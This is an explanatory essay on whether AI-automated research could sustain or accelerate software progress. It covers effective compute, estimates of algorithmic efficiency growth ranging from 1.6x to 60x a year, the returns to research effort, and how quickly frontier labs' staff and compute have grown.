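# Automated AI research and compute growth: how fast research labour must grow to sustain a software-driven speed-up

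## Software progress, research labour and compute

Software progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means getting more out of a given amount of computing power through better algorithms or better training data. Along with growth in computing power itself, it is one of the two main sources of improvement in what AI systems can do. Researchers and engineers produce software progress by devising changes to how they build and train models, then running experiments to see which changes work. AI companies have hired more of these people every year and bought more chips for their experiments, and lately they have also used AI systems to do some of the research. This could create a loop in which better systems do more research and the research yields better systems. Whether such a loop would speed up, hold steady or fade out depends on a few quantities, some of which researchers can measure.

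### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, and the relationship has been regular enough for researchers to use it to measure other kinds of improvement. Progress from increasing training compute is called conventional scaling.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If a model of a given ability took 900 units of compute last year and takes 300 today, efficiency has tripled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that efficiency had risen 700-fold by 2026, as measured by the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

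Software progress means growth in algorithmic efficiency, though the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading because the growth can come from better data as well as better algorithms. Anson Ho argues in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, a 2026 essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, that much of the gain plausibly comes from data, which developers now filter far more heavily and often generate with other models. These gains count as efficiency because each operation achieves more when the data is good.

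Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer trained last year's best model with 10^25 operations. This year it uses four times as many, and better algorithms and data make each operation three times as effective. The new model is then about as capable as one trained with last year's methods on 12 × 10^25 operations, so effective compute has grown 12x.

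*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that relies on effective compute, lists several weaknesses of the concept. One is that new methods may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they create new ones. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, shows the difference. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. This greatly reduced the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but it does not by itself make the best model more capable.

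*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds generally, the two factors in the worked example are not fully separate, and part of the 3x would disappear if the developer stopped growing its training runs. Multiplying the two factors is still a useful approximation, and most of the literature does it, but it overstates software progress whenever compute is growing fast.

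### From growth factors to growth rates

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an OpenAI paper with an early statement of the effective-compute idea, estimated that effective compute in the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Training compute contributed a factor of 300,000 and efficiency a factor of 25. Because these factors multiply, counting doublings is a better way to compare them than taking their ratio, which would suggest that compute mattered 12,000 times as much. Compute doubled about 18 times and efficiency between four and five times, so compute grew roughly four times as fast.

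The natural logarithm does the same job as counting doublings, and it turns multiplication into addition. The growth rate of a quantity, in the sense that the formulas need, is the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor. For the worked example:

- training compute: ln 4 = 1.39
- algorithmic efficiency: ln 3 = 1.10
- effective compute: ln 12 = 2.48, the sum of the other two

Conventional scaling therefore accounted for about 56% of that year's growth and software progress for about 44%. By the same measure, software progress of 9x a year is twice as fast as 3x a year, because 9x is two triplings.

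Percentage increases cannot replace logarithmic growth rates here, because the ratio between two percentage increases depends on the period measured. In the example, efficiency rises by 200% and compute by 300% over one year, a ratio of 0.67. Over two years at the same pace, they rise by 800% and 1,500%, and the ratio drops to 0.53. The ratio of the logarithmic rates is 0.79 over any period. This matters because the argument about automated research depends on ratios of growth rates, above all the ratio of growth in efficiency to growth in the effort spent raising it.

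Some sources give doubling or halving times. For example, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. That is a 2.8x reduction a year, which later work usually rounds to 3x.

### From research effort to capability

AI research draws on three inputs: staff, experiment compute and research inference compute. Experiment compute is the computing power used for trial runs and tests, rather than for the final training run of a model that a company releases. Research inference compute runs AI systems that do research work themselves, by writing code, launching experiments and reading the results ("inference" means running a model after its training is over). The same chips can often do either kind of work, or train the next model, so a lab that puts more chips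 on one use has fewer for the others.

| Quantity | Symbol | What it is | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labour | L | Thinking and engineering work, by people or AI systems | Research effort |
| Experiment compute | E | Computing power for trial runs and tests | Research effort |
| Research inference compute | K | Computing power that runs AI systems on research work | Research labour, through its automated part |
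| Research effort | R | Labour and experiment compute in one measure | Growth of efficiency |
| Algorithmic efficiency | A | Inverse of the training compute for a fixed capability | Capability |
| Training compute | T | Operations that train a model | Capability |

The order of events runs roughly as follows. Labour and experiment compute combine into research effort. Research effort adds to algorithmic efficiency, which accumulates, because a lab does not forget last year's discoveries. Efficiency and training compute together determine how capable the next model is. That model then goes to work in the lab, where it runs on research inference compute and adds to research labour, and the circuit closes. Cunningham and colleagues call it the core feedback loop. (In their notation L covers people only, and AI systems enter on their own.)

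Research effort affects how fast efficiency grows, and affects the level of efficiency only through that growth. A lab that kept its staff and experiment budget constant would keep making discoveries, though perhaps more slowly.

Automated research labour is better measured by the human work it saves than by hours of running time. If a thousand AI agents run all day and save the staff 200 days of work, their labour should count as 200 researcher-days. The supply can grow because a lab buys more chips, or because its AI systems become better researchers or need less compute to run. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the simplest version of this relationship, in which AI labour equals the compute devoted to it times the efficiency of the AI. Doubling the efficiency therefore lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers.

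The number of AI researchers that a given amount of compute can support depends on how efficiently models run, but nearly all the measurements are of how efficiently they are trained. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gains in running efficiency, which give more researchers of the same quality, from gains in training efficiency, which give better ones. It can put both into one equation only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in training efficiency, an assumption it calls potentially questionable. The term "effective compute" can also cause confusion, because *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it for the research work that a stock of running AI systems supplies, rather than for training compute times algorithmic efficiency.

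### Three claims about acceleration

Discussions of automated AI research often run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

One claim is that AI speeds up research. It holds for any lab whose engineers get more done with AI than without it. This case fits the broadest definition in the table that opens Cunningham and colleagues' paper, a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs return to it as inputs. Such loops are common. Better chips run better chip-design software, for example, but this has not led to runaway growth in the chip industry.

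A stronger-sounding claim is that software progress outpaces conventional scaling, meaning that efficiency grows faster than training compute. This is false in the worked example, where efficiency grew 3x a year (a rate of 1.10) and compute grew 4x (a rate of 1.39). Efficiency would have to grow by more than 4x a year to make it true. But the claim could also become true even if AI contributed nothing. If a chip shortage held the growth of training compute to 2x a year (a rate of 0.69), efficiency would outpace it while still growing at its old 3x.

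Another claim is that AI systems would keep accelerating software progress even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stayed constant. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. No lab intends to freeze its inputs, but the thought experiment separates the effect of the software feedback loop from the effect of money, since better AI also earns revenue, which buys chips.

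A simple test of whether growth will accelerate is to hold the outside inputs fixed until efficiency has tripled, then see how much faster the lab is adding efficiency than before. If that pace has exactly tripled, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If it has more than tripled, growth accelerates, and if it has less than tripled, growth slows. Equivalently, growth accelerates if the elasticity of new improvements with respect to the existing level of efficiency exceeds one. This elasticity is the percentage change in new improvements when efficiency rises by 1%, and it must include the help that better AI gives to research.

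Self-sustaining acceleration need not be fast. If efficiency grew 1.5x one year and 1.6x the next, with everything else frozen, progress would be accelerating, but a competitor whose training compute grew 4x a year would still advance much faster. A large and fast acceleration from software alone is usually called a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues have in mind years of advances compressed into months or less, and they regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for it. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter definition in their table, where "intelligence explosion" means only that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. That is a property of equations more than a forecast. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally, and he shows that growth can outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite in finite time.

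### Good's argument and "recursive self-improvement"

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In a note for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, described three uses: any feedback from AI into AI research, feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and AI that develops its successor with no human help. A company can therefore announce that recursive self-improvement has begun and mean only the first. Cunningham (2026), *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the main variants, including two from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic: a "maximalist" one, in which a system designs its successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI labs compounds. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive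 self-improvement"?*, instead distinguishes AI researchers who replace human ones from a single model that rewrites itself while keeping its memories and goals. Ord uses the phrase broadly enough to include gains that die out. The nine economists abandoned it as a technical term.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

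The last step does not follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every machine builds a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than 22% better than the first. More generally, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automatable AI research from self-sustaining acceleration. AI research is automatable once AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. That alone is not enough for self-sustaining acceleration, because improvements may become harder to find, or some input other than labour may run short.

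Improvements seem to become harder to find. Chan and colleagues note that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken more and more research labour, and the same may be true of AI research. For their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. The ratio of the two growth rates, which economists call the returns to research effort, r, is therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. Taken at face value, this means that AI labs have had to triple their effort each year to keep efficiency growing at the same pace.

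Hiring cannot sustain rapid growth in research labour for long. A lab with 5,000 researchers that tripled its staff annually would employ 405,000 after four years. If diminishing returns make each software gain harder than the last, how fast must research labour grow to sustain a given pace of software progress, or to make it outpace compute growth? Can automation supply that labour growth, at first because companies buy more chips to run AI researchers, and later, perhaps, through the improvements those researchers make?

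## How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown

To work out how much research labour software progress requires, we need to know how fast that progress has been. Published estimates range from 1.6x to 60x a year. Some of the spread is noise, but much of the rest arises because the studies cover different years, stages of training and model sizes. For a while most people used 3x a year, the figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers models released between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho, its first author, now puts the pace closer to 10x, though he says in his essay for Epoch AI that his guess might change from day to day.

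Estimating the growth of algorithmic efficiency from past models requires knowing each model's training compute, capability and release date. Only the release date is easy to find. Companies often keep training compute secret, and capability is hard to track with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Once the best models answer nearly every question, scores stop rising even if the models keep improving. This happens to most recent benchmarks within a year or two.

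### Following one level of capability

The simplest method is to fix a level of capability and track how quickly the least compute that any model has needed to reach it falls. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* did this for image recognition. According to the summary in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7x a year. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 that Cunningham and colleagues report is the same kind of measurement, and comes to about 2.5x a year over seven years. Both rates are fast compared with other software. For example, solvers for linear programming, a common type of optimisation, became about nine times as fast between 2001 and 2020, or 12% a year.

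The highest published figure also comes from this method. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied it to models from 2023 to 2025, drawing lines through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he reported that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by 16x to 60x a year. His overall guess, as Epoch AI lists it, is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

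These lines often pass through only a few points, so a single pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or 244 million-fold. One of Scher's capability bands gives 30,000x a year. Ho discards such results and looks at the median across bands, but says they undermine his trust in the approach. Missing compute figures are another weakness. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher accepted this but expected the gaps to bias his estimate downwards, and pointed to several bands with falls of 16x to 26x a year.

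As the word "catch-up" in his title suggests, Scher's figures are a better measure of how quickly followers can match an existing system than of how quickly the leaders improve. Distillation lets followers match a stronger model without much compute but does little for a lab at the frontier, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model.

### Fitting capability, compute and date together

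The other method fits an equation relating capability to training compute and date, using models of every capability level at once. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* did this with a hundred image-recognition models and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or 2.5x a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* extended the approach to more than 200 language models. After an update to the data, its estimate of 3x a year has a 95% interval from 1.5x to 64x.

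The 2024 paper assumed that software quality depended only on the date, although some labs have better methods than others at any given time. If labs with better methods also tend to choose larger or smaller training runs, the fit cannot separate the effect of the methods from the effect of the compute. Parker Whitfill showed that this could make the estimate too high or too low, and Ho concedes that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than his paper found.

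Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with worn-out benchmarks by putting many of them on one scale. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Because many models have been scored on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place all models and benchmarks on a common scale, even when two models have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI uses this approach to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

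To get from capability to efficiency, they then assumed that

C = k ln T + b

where T is training compute, k is the gain in capability from each unit of log compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained to the same recipe, so that compute was the main thing that differed within a generation. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would have to raise ln T by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, which means multiplying compute by about 6. So the estimate is 6x a year.

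The estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from very few models. The first two Llama generations give 5x and 4x, while Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the authors are suspicious of that last result but can't explain it. The intervals for the three generations together run from 1x to 50x. Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, also raises the central estimate to 9x.

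Two more estimates seem to support a figure near 3x. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated 3x with a statistical model, with a 95% interval from 2x to 40x. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed 4x in 2025. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against being reassured by such agreement. It argues that Amodei's guess and the 2024 estimate agree with a third figure, also about 3x, only by coincidence, because the third figure measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

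Progress may also have sped up since the period the 3x estimate covers. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. However, their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, and capability can grow faster for reasons other than software. Still, the rate could have been 3x from 2012 to 2023 and higher since.

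### Gains that grow with the training run

The equation C = k ln T + b also assumes that an improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor in a small training run as in a huge one. Ho and colleagues say this may be false, but they lacked the data to test it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested it by training old and new designs side by side.

The MIT-led team first ran ablations, reversing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text). Most of the improvements, which included newer activation functions, normalisation methods and optimisers, each reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. Because the gains overlapped, the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, gave 7.9x rather than the 21.7x obtained by multiplying the separate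 gains.

Next the team trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and plotted loss against compute. In both designs, loss above a fixed floor falls as a power of compute, but the exponent is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If an LSTM reaches some loss with C operations, a transformer reaches the same loss with a number proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.28, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The first version of the paper reported that this advantage rose from 6.3x to 26x in the experiments, and a 2026 revision reports 7.9x at one level of loss and 29x at a lower one. A transformer without the refinements made after 2017 has an exponent of 0.089, so those refinements barely changed the exponent.

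A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Advice from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, favoured larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. For large training runs, the efficiency lost to a wrong division grows with the size of the run. The team calculated this gain from published formulas, assuming developers had followed the advice of their day.

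Extrapolated to about 10^23 operations, the size of a notable training run in 2025, the first version's total gain over the LSTM is more than 20,000x. The revision stops at a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which accounts for much of the drop in its total to 3,360x:

- LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan scaling: 352x
- Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling: 3.7x
- everything else that the paper counts: 2.6x

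The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The share was 91% in the first version, according to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

Growth in compute can show up as "software progress" even when algorithms don't change. Suppose all research had stopped in 2017 and labs had kept training the same transformer with about four times as much compute each year. The transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM would still have risen every year, and an outside statistician would have reported steady algorithmic progress. The paper gives a similar example with the mixture-of-experts transformer, a current design that uses only part of its network for each piece of text. As training runs grow, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

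Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) estimates how much of the efficiency gain would remain without the growth in compute. Using the first version's figures, it compares the 21,400x gain along the historical path (about 3.3x a year) with a 155x gain if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations (about 1.9x a year). Almost all of the smaller gain comes from the switch to the transformer, so a lab that froze its training compute today could not count on getting it. This matters for forecasts of what automated researchers could achieve on fixed compute.

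The experiments were very small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the final experiments ran for three days on eight graphics processors. The LSTM runs stayed below about 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation covers five or six orders of magnitude. The team shifted the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves matched to the measured loss at 10^16 operations. The total gain by 2023 then ranges from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x per year over 11 years. This range does not account for the possibility that the straight lines bend at larger scales, or that LSTMs could have scaled better with years of tuning like those that transformers received.

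There is also evidence that the paper understates scale dependence. It counts the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant 2x, whereas Forethought cites one study that puts it at 7x for 10^22 operations and another that puts it at 20x for 10^20, with the gain rising with compute in both. However, Ho notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if algorithmic gains depend on scale. The finding seems sound to me only in a weaker form, that a substantial part of measured efficiency growth needed larger training runs. The exact share is still very uncertain.

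### Better data

Algorithms may not be the main source of the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year their efficiency should differ about a million-fold. Yet Ho points out that the two designs do not look that different. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that the larger change was in the training data. From his experience, Millidge can name few algorithmic changes with a massive effect. The main one is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which also depends on good datasets. He thinks better data has had a far larger effect than most of the others.

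Ho likewise credits data with much of the gain and adds that developers now spend billions of dollars on it. But he doubts the arithmetic, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs and still found very fast progress.

The most direct test is in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They took one public model recipe and one public training dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text. At the largest budget, six years of better data raised training efficiency 12.0x, and six years of better model recipes raised it 3.7x. Measured as exponential growth rates, data improved about 1.9 times as fast as recipes.

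The model and data gains together came to 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. That is far less than the 44x they would give if they multiplied, and only slightly more than the gain from data alone. The paper describes the gains as mostly independent because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap a good deal, as the effects of model changes also did in the MIT ablations.

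Tests on small models may overstate the value of clean data. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large model can absorb almost any text and does worse if filtering leaves so little that it must train on the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han also think that 3.7x understates the value of the model recipes, whose main contribution was to keep very large training runs stable and affordable. And the experiment leaves out text written by models or commissioned from experts, which the labs now rely on.

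*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did not measure the effect of better data, because its team trained every model on the same dataset. It takes an estimate of at most 3x from other studies, calls it highly uncertain, and leaves it out of the 3,360x total. Better data could explain some of the gap between that total and the 22,000x that the 2024 estimate implies for the same years.

### The gap in post-training

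Nearly all these measurements cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything that follows, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning, so these estimates largely leave out the stage behind much of the recent progress.

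The available numbers come from the list in Epoch AI's essay. Early reasoning models gained the equivalent of roughly 10x in training compute on science and mathematics benchmarks, and a 2023 study estimated gains of 5x to 30x from individual post-training techniques. These are one-off gains, and they do not show how often new ones arrive. Part of the reasoning models' advantage also comes from using more compute when they run. The only yearly rate is 3x, an informal estimate that Anthropic published without giving its reasons. Outside researchers cannot produce much better estimates, because companies publish too little about how much compute they use for post-training.

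Researchers also don't know whether post-training gains depend on scale, and no study has yet measured how the gains change with compute. Forethought suspects that they do depend on scale. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. Small models also seem to stop improving earlier than large ones.

### A range for calculations

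The table lists the main estimates from lowest to highest.

| Source | Factor per year | Interval | Growth rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x (one standard deviation) | 0.45 | Pre-training, small models, public recipes and data, 2019–2025 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1x | 1.8x to 2.6x (exponent gap changed by 25%) | 0.74 | Pre-training algorithms, extrapolated from small models, 2012–2023 |
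| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) | 1.10 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) | 1.10 | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1x to 50x (95%, across Llama generations) | 1.79 | Mostly pre-training, algorithms and data |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) | 2.30 | All training, including post-training |
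| MIRI (Scher's overall guess) | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) | 3.00 | Mostly pre-training, catch-up to existing levels, 2023–2025 |

The two lowest figures are the best controlled, but they are poor estimates of total progress at the frontier because they leave out post-training and most of what labs keep secret. Scher's figure probably overestimates frontier progress because it includes the advantage of copying. Ho's 10x does cover total frontier progress, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Cunningham and colleagues list efficiency growth inside the labs among the biggest unknowns that company data could resolve.

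Calculations about research labour should therefore use both 3x and 10x a year, with 2x and 50x as outer limits. Moving from 3x to 10x roughly doubles both the continuous growth rate, from 1.10 to 2.30 a year, and the implied returns to research effort. If a calculation holds training compute fixed, a figure near 2x is a safer starting point, because some of the historical growth came from larger training runs.

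## How fast research staff and compute have grown

While algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year, or perhaps growing even faster, the companies behind the gains were also growing quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have doubled or tripled their staff each year, and OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year. The leading companies don't publish how many researchers they employ or how much computing power their experiments use, so outsiders estimate both from total headcount, chip sales, electricity capacity and cloud bills, each of which needs some correction.

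### Staff

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier labs grew 2x to 3x a year between 2023 and 2025. They take the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024 from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

Other labs have grown more slowly. Market-research firms estimate that OpenAI had about 7,400 employees in 2025 and was growing 2.0x a year, and that Anthropic had about 2,300 and was growing 2.4x a year. Google DeepMind, an older lab with about 6,700 employees, grew 1.4x a year, though the data for it are sparser. At these rates, the three labs' combined staff grew about 1.7x in a year. This combined rate may be a better measure of the labour behind industry-wide efficiency gains, since labs learn from one another's work.

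Press reports and market-research firms give different headcounts. Their counts for OpenAI agreed until the end of 2023, but since then the press figures have been about half as large. The press counts seem the safer guide to OpenAI's size, because the market-research firms don't publish their methods and Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned against the higher numbers for his company. The choice of source affects OpenAI's estimated growth rate less than its estimated size. OpenAI grew 1.7x a year based on press counts and about 2x based on the firms' counts (0.53 and 0.69 as natural-log rates). Anthropic grew 3x a year based on press counts.

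A bigger problem is that both kinds of count include all staff. Whitfill and Wu used headcounts from PitchBook, a market-research firm, which don't separate researchers and engineers from other staff. They point out that this doesn't matter if the ratio of research staff to other staff stays constant, but recent hiring suggests the ratio is falling. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. By March 2026, research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Job postings are an imperfect guide to staffing, since one posting may lead to ten hires or none, but the shift towards sales is large.

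Suppose a lab's total headcount grows from 2,000 to 4,000 while its research staff grows from 1,000 to 1,500. The log growth rate is 0.69 for headcount but 0.41 for research staff, so using headcount would overstate the growth rate of the lab's research labour by about 70%.

Even an exact count of researchers would treat a new graduate and the inventor of a major technique as the same amount of labour. Employers value some researchers far more than others. In 2025, for example, Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages to join its new AI lab. If companies hire the strongest candidates first, later hires add less and research labour grows more slowly than the number of researchers. The opposite could also happen, because a lab that becomes rich and famous can attract people who would once have turned it down. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish staff numbers by seniority,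 with researchers and engineers listed separately, which would at least show how the mix has changed. Until then, 2x to 3x is a reasonable range for the fastest-growing companies, with growth in research labour probably in the lower half.

### Four measures of compute

Published figures for the growth of AI compute range from 2.5x to 5x a year, largely because some measure the compute used to train one model, while others measure the world's stock of AI chips, the capacity of newly sold chips, or what companies spend.

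The training compute of the most notable models has grown 4.1x a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues give 4x to 5x. Some of this growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. If that rate held over the whole period, the remaining growth, about 2.9x a year, would come from using more chips, using faster chips or using chips more efficiently. There is little data on the training compute of closed models released since early 2025, so it is hard to know whether the largest runs have followed the trend.

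The world's stock of AI chips has grown more slowly, at about 3.3x a year since 2022. Statisticians usually count this stock in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Data centres take time to install new chips, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running by then.

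Newly sold capacity has grown more slowly still. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The total stock of computing power can grow faster than sales for a while because it was small when the surge began. For example, a stock of 10 units triples to 30 in a year when 20 units are sold. If sales then grow 2.5x a year, they add 50 units the next year and 125 the year after, so the stock grows 2.7x and then 2.6x. Unless sales growth speeds up again, growth in the real stock should also fall towards 2.5x a year.

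The labs' spending on compute has grown faster than sales of computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the growth of compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Figures in Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) imply a similar growth rate for Anthropic, about 4.1x a year. Its compute spending rose 5.9x in 15 months, from $0.94 billion in the first quarter of 2025 (251% of its $376 million revenue) to $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (48% of $11.6 billion).

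A few labs can increase their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, so it had room to increase its share.

### From spending to computing power

Experiments run on chips rather than dollars, so a figure for spending needs correcting for the price of compute. The growth factor of the quantity is the growth factor of spending divided by that of the price. With logarithmic rates, the division becomes a subtraction:

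growth rate of compute = growth rate of spending − growth rate of its price

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 45% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025 (49% after adjusting for inflation). A unit of performance therefore cost about 31% less each year, a price growth rate of −0.37. OpenAI's spending grew 3x a year, a rate of 1.10, so its computing power should have grown at a rate of 1.10 + 0.37 = 1.47, or 4.3x a year.

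OpenAI's disclosures about its electricity capacity allow an estimate of compute growth that doesn't depend on prices. The data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses the specifications of the chips OpenAI was probably using to estimate that its computing capacity rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then to about 1.7 million. That is 17x in two years, or about 4.1x a year, close to the price-corrected figure.

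The correction is less reliable over short periods. Performance per dollar barely improved from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. Labs also rent most of their chips, and rents can rise while chips improve. Hourly rents rose by about 30% in 2026. Anthropic's 4x growth in spending would have bought 5.8x as much compute if its costs had followed chip prices, but only 3.1x as much if it had paid 30% more for the same capacity.

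Anthropic has paid high prices for some of its recent capacity. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, demand exceeded the capacity the company had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at well above the price of its long-term agreements. It also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. By comparison, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on all its cloud compute in 2025, when its fleet reached 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

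### How labs divide their research compute

A lab's total compute can grow faster or slower than its compute for experiments, because the lab also uses compute to serve customers. Research and model training together took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and a larger share in 2024, so compute for those two uses must have grown more slowly than the total.

A rough calculation suggests that about 3x a year is a more plausible growth rate for research compute than the whole fleet's 4x. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. If half of the $16 billion it reportedly spent in 2025 went to the same purpose, that spending rose 1.6x, to $8 billion. This would have bought about 2.3x as much compute if OpenAI's costs followed the average trend in chip prices, or about 3.1x as much if they followed the faster improvement in chips sold in 2025, which offered 91%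 more performance per dollar than those sold in 2024. The inputs come from separate reports and may not use the same accounting, so even the first digit of these results is uncertain.

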